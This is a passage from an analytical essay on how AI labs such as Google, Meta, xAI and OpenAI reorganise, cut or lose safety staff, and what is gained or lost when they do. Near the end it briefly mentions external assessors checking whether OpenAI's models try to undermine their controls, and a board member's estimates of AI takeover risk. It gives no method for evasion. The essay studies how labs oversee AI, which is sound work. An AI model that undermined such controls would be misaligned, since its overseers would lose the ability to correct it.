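Some of the staff feared they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. For instance, a researcher who doesn't know that the developers have given a chatbot long-term memory won't think to study whether lonely users become more attached to it. These staff also worried that their research would become less independent and that they would miss threats. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

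In 2026 Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said that by "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" it was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Pichai's similar promise in 2024 was to bring staff closer to the models.

Both reasons could be sound. Teams scattered across a large company may repeat each other's studies, and Google uses AI in many products outside DeepMind. The people it moved out of DeepMind may also be only partly the same people it had moved in. But Google did not explain in its 2026 statement why the argument for sitting near the models no longer applied. The refused transfers make this harder to understand, because Google could have let a few of those who asked stay if it still valued their contact with developers. It may have refused the transfers so that the group stayed whole, but that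 would mean it put contact among responsibility staff ahead of contact with developers.

### Access and independence

A safety team near the model builders has better *access*, meaning its members see the models early and learn of changes quickly. A team with its own head has more *independence* and can report bad news without harming its prospects. The table compares the two arrangements with OpenAI's structure after its 2026 changes.

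| | Separate safety team | Embedded safety staff | OpenAI after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety lead's pay? | A senior executive outside research and product | A research or product executive | Not public; Jain's line runs through Glaese to Chen |
| Who can delay a release? | The chief executive, on the team's advice | The chief executive, though staff may get a problem fixed sooner | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
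| Who sees all risks together? | The team and its head | Only a manager or committee above the teams | Jain and the Safety Advisory Group |

The labs keep pay decisions private, so the reporting line is the best available guide to them. Pay matters even when everybody is honest. Suppose Ines's result could mean either that a model is dangerous or that her test is faulty, and checking would take two weeks. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date will probably find it easier to believe that the test is faulty. He can ask her to check after the launch, and hold the trouble she caused against her at her next review, without ordering her to change anything.

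Neither arrangement gives safety staff a veto. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive delegate release decisions and does not require the delegate to come from outside research. If the delegate were a research executive, one person could be responsible for building a model, judging its risks and releasing it, unless the board stepped in.

Embedded staff can make up for some of this, because they often don't need a formal delay to get a problem fixed. If Ines tells an engineer on Tuesday that a model gives away too much about growing bacteria, the engineer may have fixed it by Friday. Public accounts of safety teams probably understate this advantage, since nobody announces a problem that was fixed before it reached a launch meeting. But a quiet fix may leave no record. When a separate team objects in writing, a successor can read the objection, and if the chief executive overrules it,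 the board can find out why.

Google's 2026 move does not fit the trade-off between access and independence well. The 90 staff left the division that builds Gemini, but they expected to lose independence as well as access. Moving a safety team makes it more independent only if its new boss has less to lose from bad news than the old one did. The staff's new division represents Google to governments, so it has its own interest in their results. For example, a study that found a chatbot was making teenagers more anxious would be awkward for colleagues who were arguing against new rules on chatbots that same month.

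A lab could try to keep both advantages by seating evaluators with the model builders while the head of safety reports to the chief executive or the board and keeps a small group to compare results across all the risks. This would only partly solve the problem, because the head would depend on the embedded staff for information, and those staff would still depend on research managers for promotion. The head of safety would also need a say in the embedded staff's pay reviews.

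## The view that smaller organisations work better

A lab that lays off safety staff loses most of what they know, so its managers need a stronger argument than they would for moving them within the lab. They usually say that a smaller group decides faster, that two teams were doing the same job, that software can now do the routine checking, or that a research plan has failed.

### Why a small team might do better

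A team of twelve contains 66 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other (12 × 11 ÷ 2). A team of six contains 15, so halving the team removes more than three quarters of the pairs. Few people at a lab talk to everyone, but the arithmetic helps to explain why large groups spend so much of the week in meetings.

Fewer layers of management can also help a warning reach decision-makers quickly and without being softened. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, finds a serious problem in a new model. In a large company she tells her team lead, who tells a director, who tells a vice-president. Each may take two days to pass it on and may make it sound a little less alarming. In a small company she can speak that same morning to the person who decides on the launch.

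However, a small team has less slack. Ines caught the faulty biology score because she had time to read forty transcripts on a hunch, and she would probably have missed it if she had been doing two people's jobs. A small team also depends more on each member. The lab can cope with one resignation if three people can run the biology test, but it may lose the test if only Ines can run it and she leaves. The case for smaller teams is therefore stronger when a lab cuts duplicate posts and layers of management than when it cuts the only people who check something.

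### Meta's cuts of October 2025

On October 22, 2025, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that he was cutting about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. He wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing" (Nusca, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*). The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, reported that just under 3,000 employees remained in the division after the cuts, so Meta removed roughly one in six of its jobs there.

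Wang cut the 600 jobs from product teams, infrastructure teams and FAIR, the research lab that Yann LeCun founded in 2013. He spared TBD Lab, the new unit that trains Meta's next models, and kept hiring for it. According to *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025), people inside Meta considered the division "bloated", with FAIR and the product teams competing for computing power. That competition was a real problem, and a smaller division may well have eased it. But by sparing TBD Lab, Wang also chose to favour the research closest to Meta's next model.

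Most of the 600 were researchers and engineers rather than safety staff. Meta encouraged them to apply for other jobs in the company and expected most to find one, according to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). If they did, Meta kept much of their knowledge, though their new teams may not have been able to use it.

Making each person more "load-bearing", in Wang's phrase, also makes each later resignation more damaging, a drawback he did not mention. If 3,000 people do the work of 3,600, each has a fifth more to do.

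### What happens when access ends at once

Meta told at least some of the people it was laying off that their jobs would end on November 21. Until then they were in a "non-working notice period", without access to Meta's internal systems, but could look for another job at the company. Meta offered 16 weeks' severance pay plus two weeks for every completed year of service, minus the notice period. Someone with three years' service would therefore get 22 weeks' pay in total, including about four for the notice period.

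If a lab treated Ines this way, she would lose her chance to hand over her work. She could not finish a half-written note or point out which of six similarly named folders holds the current questions. Automatic tests running under her account might stop, and her colleagues might not notice for weeks. Her successor could call her, but Ines could not look anything up, and she might worry that discussing confidential work from home would breach her contract.

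The security reason for doing this is serious. A frontier lab's most valuable property is a set of files, including the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. An angry employee with the right access could copy secrets in an afternoon or damage a system that others rely on. Nearly everyone who loses a job would do neither, but the employer can't tell in advance who might, and one theft could do far more harm than several hundred bad handovers.

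This reason is weaker when the company announces the layoffs in advance. In late April 2026 Meta told all its staff that it would cut a tenth of them on May 20, which gave anyone who wanted to copy files almost four weeks to do it. Staff could have used the same weeks to write handover notes, but they had little reason to, because none of them knew who would go and the notes would have made them easier to replace.

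A lab could reduce the damage without leaving every account open by giving departing safety staff a supervised week with read-only access, or by paying them to answer questions during their notice. The most reliable protection is to have a second person run each important test a few times a year, because this also works when somebody resigns in anger or falls ill.

### Software in place of risk reviewers

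On the same day as Wang's memo, Meta laid off more than 100 people in the division that reviews new products for privacy and safety risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process and no longer needed as many roles.

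These reviewers mostly looked at features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which is different work from testing whether a model could help make a weapon. Still, this is the clearest case of a large AI company saying that software can do the work of people who look for harm.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) had described the plan that May, based on internal documents. Previously, a product team could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but not by default. The documents showed that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk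 assessments and was considering automated reviews for AI safety and for risks to young people.

Meta disputed this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people decide in advance what a product must do, and the system applies their rules. If the system flags an issue or the rules don't cover something, he said, the case goes to a person.

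Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose reviewers write a rule that any feature that stores users' locations must delete them after 90 days. People made that decision, and software can apply it more reliably than a tired reviewer. But a feature may then launch without anyone at Meta having looked at it. That matters little for a deletion rule but much more for a risk the questionnaire doesn't ask about, because the system can send an unfamiliar risk to an expert only if somebody's answers reveal it.

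The people who give those answers work on the product. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks, but he accepted that Meta could streamline its reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, went further, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, provided that people keep a check on it.

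By March 2026 Meta had made AI central to its whole risk review programme. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI now does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and serious problems. He wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He also described wasted effort under the old system, where experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start.

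Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year. Software that saved three hours on each of 20,000 reviews would save 60,000 hours, or the work of about 33 full-time employees. So automation could plausibly account for a good part of the job cuts without any loss of scrutiny. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reached a similar view for a different reason. Meta had nearly doubled its revenue between 2020 and 2024 and bought 11 businesses in two of those years, so its compliance processes were probably untidy, and it may simply have tidied them up. On the other hand, The Week mentioned reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing products down, which would give them a reason to shrink the team even if the software were mediocre.

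Meta's main safeguard is that people audit the automated decisions afterwards. If the system handled 18,000 reviews a year and wrongly cleared one in 500, it would make 36 mistakes. Auditors who rechecked one decision in twenty would find about two of them, by which time users would already have the features. Those two may be enough to reveal a faulty rule that caused many of the others, but they would not reveal unrelated mistakes. Human reviewers also miss problems, and without their error rate nobody can say whether 36 is better or worse than before.

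### Meta's larger cuts in 2026

Meta's managers then tried to apply the same thinking to the whole company. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, in which AI would take over much of the daily work and "talent-dense" groups of employees would oversee it. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by bdnews24, revealed the plan. Executives explored cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta confirmed this but said that moving people to other jobs had always been an option, and that it had never meant to carry out every scenario.

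On May 20 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The cuts included cybersecurity staff and the *integrity* teams, which remove harmful content and hate speech, according to VCPost's *Meta Claims Layoffs Are Part of ‘Continued Effort’* (2026). In its emails to laid-off staff, Meta gave two reasons, efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments we're making". The second reason doesn't depend on small teams working better, and a company that cuts jobs to pay for chips can lose useful safety staff.

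Meta also moved 7,000 people into new AI groups that week. Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, promised a "flatter" structure and "smaller teams", which she believed would make staff more productive and their work more rewarding, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reported that one of the new groups had about 2,000 employees and around 50 for each manager. A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week meeting those 50 people individually would have 48 minutes for each. An employee who wanted to give a warning would have fewer layers of management to go through, but might struggle to get time with their manager.

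By June at least 11 Meta units had replaced teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all with the title "builder". Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, which summarises the Reuters investigation, also gives some internal figures that bear on the results. Compared with a year earlier:

- code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220%
- changes that reached users rose 36%
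- major technical and security incidents rose 40%
- the time that staff spent resolving these incidents rose 70%

Incidents rose by about as much as the changes that reached users, so Meta may have had more incidents mainly because it released more. The increase in time spent resolving them is more worrying. If 40% more incidents took 70% more time, the average incident took about a fifth longer to resolve. Losing the people who knew the systems best would have this effect, but so would AI tools producing code that nobody understood well, and Meta was pushing AI agents hard at the time. The comparison with the previous year can't separate the two causes.

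In June, hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's new AI customer support tool to get into high-profile Instagram accounts. Meta had recently cut cybersecurity jobs, though the flaw could date from long before the cuts.

Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second round of cuts, due in November, hours before the first began. In July he told employees that AI agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected. Meta had therefore based the size of its cuts partly on what it expected software to be able to do soon. If a lab makes the same mistake with safety staff, its checks will have a gap until the software improves or it hires replacements.

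Meta was hiring safety specialists during the same months. In June it recruited three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, to help test and improve its AI safety protocols (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). Four months later it let go of the staff it had hired from the start-up. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

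Four months is too short to build up much institutional knowledge, so Meta probably lost less than it would have with long-serving staff. But Stone did not argue that the work was unnecessary or that software could do it. Somebody else at Meta has to start it again with whatever notes the Virtue AI group left.

### xAI after the SpaceX merger

Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on February 10, a day after Tony Wu, another co-founder, announced his. Six of the twelve original founders had left by then, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026).

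The leaders of xAI's safety teams left around the same time. They included Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Norman Mu, who had led safety training for its models. In his farewell post on X, Mu credited his team with xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards (short safety reports on its models) and its first rounds of safety training.

By mid-March only two co-founders remained, and Musk was rebuilding the company "from the ground up" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Eventually every co-founder but Musk left. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models had also left since the merger, through layoffs, firings and resignations. This mixture makes the xAI case hard to classify. Musk said that he had to "part with some people" to "improve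 speed of execution", but that can't explain the resignations.

Some former employees offered a different explanation. In the Verge report *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, one said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and wanted the model to be less restricted, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

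*Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, TechCrunch's account, traces these strong claims to only two former employees, at least one of whom left before the February departures. Mu's list also shows that "zero safety" is an exaggeration, at least for the period when his team was there. But if the claims are even roughly right, xAI neglected safety before most of these people left, and their departures would be partly a result of that neglect, as departures from OpenAI seem to have been.

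A court case may provide better evidence than anonymous quotations. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California, claiming that he had repeatedly told his supervisors it was failing to prioritise safety in Grok. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). This is one side's account, but it gives a date and describes a planned meeting, so xAI's lawyers can try to disprove it.

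Former staff also cast some doubt on Musk's stated reason for the cuts. One complained that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase", which supports Musk's view that the company needed to change. But according to Futurism's *Safety Last*, he also said that xAI never overtook OpenAI or Anthropic even though "we were iterating really fast", which suggests that the problem was not a lack of speed.

Musk responded to the criticism by writing on X that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, he also argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world without massive, independent safety departments.

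Musk's point about powerless departments has some merit. A co-founder led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and it still could not get the computing power it wanted. But while Musk concluded that a company can do without a safety team, the people who worked on Superalignment concluded that such a team needs more power.

The comparison with cars and rockets is less convincing. American regulators license SpaceX's launches and can make Tesla recall its cars, so people outside both companies check their work. Failures such as a rocket explosion are also easy to see, whereas engineers may never hear that a chatbot has encouraged somebody's delusions unless it is someone's job to look. Some chatbot harms do become public, such as the sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok, but only after they have happened.

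### Microsoft, MIRI and NIST

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, and an earlier reorganisation had reduced it from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and pointed out that it had added responsible AI staff to its product teams. So it could reasonably claim to have removed some duplication. But a team that writes rules can't easily take over the work of one that helped designers apply them to particular features.

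In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had studied the theory of alignment since the 2000s, began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. Later that year it parted with its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would pursue goals. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built dangerously capable AI. They had no product to launch and had warned about the danger for longer than almost anyone, so their decision shows that an organisation can cut safety research while still caring about safety.

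In February 2025 news reports said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. The planned dismissals took no account of what people worked on, but they threatened NIST's US AI Safety Institute more than the agency's older parts, because probationary employees are mostly recent hires and the institute was only about a year old. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

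### Who chose, and who can check the replacement

| Case | Who chose | What was meant to replace the lost work | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's risk reviewers, 2025 | Meta's compliance leadership | Automated checks, with people for serious or new risks | Partly, through privacy audits |
| Meta's Virtue AI hires, 2026 | Meta | Other staff in Superintelligence Labs | Only through what Meta publishes |
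| xAI, 2026 | Musk in some cases, the leavers in others | Every employee's own attention to safety | Hardly at all |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Microsoft's management | A central office and staff in product teams | Partly, through the company's own reports |
| MIRI, 2024 | MIRI's own leaders | Public communication and policy work, a different job | Yes for the work, but hardly for its effect |
| NIST, 2025 | The US government | The remaining staff | Partly, through published evaluations |

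The people who decide what to cut often have a stake in whether that work was needed. A manager whose products launch sooner after a cut has a reason to believe that the lost work was unnecessary, whereas MIRI's leaders had to admit that much of their own research would probably not succeed in time. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask Meta for proof, although this doesn't show which organisation was right.

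Meta can also provide such evidence more easily than xAI. Radical Compliance noted that, under Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, independent auditors examine its privacy controls every other year until 2039. An auditor can ask for a sample of automated decisions and check whether an expert would have made the same decisions. But the audits cover privacy, so they may reveal little about how well the software handles AI safety or risks to teenagers. An auditor would have no specific test to repeat at xAI, where safety is every employee's duty.

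Meta could answer most of the doubts about its own system by reporting what share of automated decisions its auditors overturn, and how often serious problems turn up after launch in products that software approved compared with similar products that people approved in earlier years.

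## The view that people who leave spread safety knowledge

Many safety researchers who leave a lab continue similar work elsewhere. People who hold the fourth view think it is a mistake to count only what the old lab loses. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, moves to a lab that has no biological-risk test and builds one there. If her old lab keeps its own test running, both labs will have a test.

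### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In December 2020 seven people left OpenAI together and founded Anthropic the next year. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026) names them as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. He and his colleagues left partly because they feared OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025).

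The seven who left OpenAI had little chance to take files with them. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic on their last staff video call. In the final minutes of the call, OpenAI removed all seven, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

But they kept their methods and their habit of working together. Amodei's team had worked out *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves as it grows, and had helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the first model's training.

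Scaling laws also help a company build more capable models, so the founders spread more than safety knowledge, and they also created a competitor to OpenAI. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that they held back their chatbot, Claude, because they feared starting a race, and that OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT. The rivalry has probably added to the commercial pressure that former OpenAI safety staff complain about.

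Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and took a research programme with him. The programme combined the Superalignment team's plan for an automated alignment researcher with its paper on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the question of whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's flawed answers. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI smarter than themselves.

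At Anthropic, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another author of that paper, combined the two ideas. They worked with Wen, Qiu and colleagues on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which set nine AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a score of 0.5 means the strong model is right 70% of the time.

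Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000. OpenAI had closed the team that drew up this plan, but a rival continued work on it.

Former colleagues also sometimes work together again. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, cites a 2025 study by Leike, Kaplan and John Schulman, among others, all three of whom left OpenAI at different times. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) acknowledges Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, as reviewers. So people who no longer share an employer may still correct each other's work.

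### Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did some of the founding work on RLHF. He then set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, where he worked on testing frontier models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

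Christiano brought the committee technical knowledge and a standard for judging labs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and put that risk at 4% over the next year.

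He has continued to voice concerns about AI while on OpenAI's board. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

This is probably the best single case for the fourth view. Christiano came back with government experience and joined a board that can reverse the chief executive's release decisions, opportunities that few people who stay in a research team ever get. He remains a senior adviser at the institute, under its new name, but must now keep out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. The government can therefore no longer use the expertise in testing models that he brings to OpenAI's board.

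### A head of preparedness from Anthropic

Safety staff also move to OpenAI. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000. The job went to Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

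Scandinaro presumably knew how OpenAI's rival Anthropic sets its thresholds and argues about doubtful test results, although he could not simply hand over its confidential work. He was at least the third person to run preparedness at OpenAI, after Candela and Aleksander Madry. OpenAI had moved Madry to a role in AI reasoning in 2024.

Altman announced the hire in February 2026, less than six months before OpenAI divided the preparedness work by subject. A lab can hire an expert from a competitor and then reorganise the work before that person has had time to change much.

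### What happened to star analysts who changed banks

Nobody has measured how well safety researchers perform after changing employers. The best-known evidence on similar moves comes from Wall Street. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted an analyst as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in the industry in any of those years, based on votes by professional investors who used the analysts' research.

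Stock analysts are a good group for testing whether skill is portable, because moving to another bank changed little else about their work. Most stayed in New York, followed the same industry and served the same clients. Yet 46% of the analysts did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. In interviews, though, 85% of people on Wall Street said that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

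The type of move made a large difference:

- Analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one suffered most.
- Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years, then matched analysts who had stayed put.
- Those who moved to a bank with better resources showed no significant fall.
- Those who brought colleagues with them showed no significant fall either.

The last two results come from a later analysis, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008). Some of the average fall may reflect good luck that didn't last, since banks are most likely to poach an analyst after an unusually good year. But luck doesn't easily explain why the fall depended so much on where analysts went and whether old colleagues moved with them.

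An analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank described spending three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour. Ines would have the same problem at a new lab until she learned whom to ask.

If the pattern holds for AI, Anthropic's founders had an advantage because they moved as a group, though they also gave up a large company's resources. Leike should have lost little, because he moved between two frontier labs and later worked with a former teammate. A researcher who goes alone from a lab to a small non-profit should lose the most if the work needs a lot of computing power, but may lose very little if it is mainly theoretical.

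Groysberg and his colleagues themselves warned against generalising too far from analysts, with good reason. Analysts compete for a fixed number of places in a ranking, whereas safety researchers can help every lab by publishing a result. A researcher whose own output fell by 20% after moving could still do more good than before if the old employer had kept the work secret and the new one published it. However, a two-year dip matters more in AI than in an analyst's career, because several generations of models may come out in that time.

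The fourth view also assumes that new colleagues learn from the person who arrives. Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato tested a similar idea, again with analysts. Across 3,124 hiring events from 1996 to 2007, the performance of analysts already at the bank fell by almost 4% on average after a star arrived, according to The CFO's *The casualties of the war for talent*. IESE Insight explains that lower-status colleagues may lose resources. A lab could cause the same problem by giving a famous new safety researcher chips taken from the existing safety team.

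### Knowledge that travels and knowledge that stays

Some of what Ines knows would be just as useful at any lab. She can design a test for dangerous biological knowledge, she has learned to suspect the length limit when a strong model scores badly, and she can still call her friend the virologist for advice. But the alarm threshold she chose fits only one test and one grading program, and only people who watched her work know how often she was right. Her old lab loses the benefit of that reputation when she leaves, and no other lab gains it. A move can therefore leave the field worse off even if Ines is happy and productive in her new job.

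Training methods are among the easiest kinds of knowledge to move between labs, but they can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Christiano published the main early paper on RLHF in 2017 with Leike, then at DeepMind, and Amodei and Brown, then at OpenAI, so two labs shared the method before any of the four changed jobs. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists RLHF among the field's existing methods. People who leave add most when they take something their old lab hasn't published, such as why an experiment failed, but that is also the knowledge their contracts are most likely to protect.

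A published method may not work on a different model. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best ideas, found on two small open models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had elicited the larger model's judgements poorly, so the idea may still work. But if a method can fail when moved from a small experiment to a large model within one company, a new employer can't assume that a recruit's technique will work on its own models.

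### Whether safety staff gather where they are needed least

Critics of the fourth view object that safety researchers tend to choose employers who already care about safety. Suppose a cautious lab has 200 safety staff and a careless one has 20. If one person moves from the careless lab to the cautious one, the careless lab loses 5% of its safety staff and the cautious one gains 0.5%. The total hasn't changed, but the person has probably gone where one more researcher matters less, and won't be at the careless lab if it builds the next dangerous model.

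This objection is strongest for a lab such as xAI, whose safety leaders have left and whose owner doesn't believe in separate safety departments. It is weaker for moves to Anthropic, which trains some of the world's most capable models and so has dangerous systems to test too. A group of experts in one place can also attempt projects that scattered individuals can't.

Concentration is also a problem because the field then depends heavily on one company staying cautious. According to Huxiu, Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models but later removed the firm commitment, and Kaplan argued that stopping training would do no good. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company, by then public and worth about $1 trillion, was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to build it. If its priorities change, many of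 the people who left OpenAI over safety could again have to decide whether to leave.

Defenders of the fourth view reply that safety knowledge reaches other labs even when the people don't. Anthropic, for example, has released its tools for automated alignment research so that others can use them on their own models. This helps labs that want to use them, but a lab that has cut its safety team may have nobody with the time to try. Superalignment's struggle for chips also suggests that a good method is of little use without the computing power to run it.

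Outside evaluators can go further because they bring their own staff. METR, which grew out of Christiano's ARC, is one of four organisations that agreed in November 2026 to send assessors into OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the others as Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to control them. They will look at OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

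Earlier access matters because outsiders used to see most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Competition seems to have helped. Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic had made the same pledge (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), so a safety practice spread between the two labs without anyone changing jobs.

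But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and the pilot gives the assessors much less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

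Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". An assessor on a six-week visit can't know why an old test score was misleading unless someone who remembers still works at the lab. Outside evaluations are therefore most useful at labs that have kept experienced safety staff.

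## How many people leave, and whether safety staff leave faster

How much the four views matter in practice depends partly on how many people leave. Two firms that track careers through public information have published figures for the big labs. Neither counts safety staff separately, but their figures give a rough idea of what is normal at each lab, which is needed to interpret a count of departing safety staff.

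### How long new hires stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with data on more than 650 million people's careers, measured what share of each lab's hires were still there at the end of their second year. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

If people leave at the same rate in both years, the share who stay each year is the square root of the two-year figure. The square root of 0.80 is about 0.89, so Anthropic lost about 11% of these hires a year. The same calculation gives about 12% for DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI and 20% for Meta. After five years at these rates, a team of 20 would have about 11 of its original members left at Anthropic and about 7 at OpenAI.

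SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep accurate. It looked at employees in general, not only researchers. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list the AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

Anthropic's group was also small. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in one year, apparently 2023. Anyone who had worked there for two years by the end of 2024 must have joined before that growth. In a group of about 80 people, chance alone could move the retention rate by nine percentage points either way, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI probably reflects a real difference.

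A two-year retention figure also misses many of the departures that worry people most. For instance, David Robinson and Miles Brundage would both count as retained by OpenAI, even though they left.

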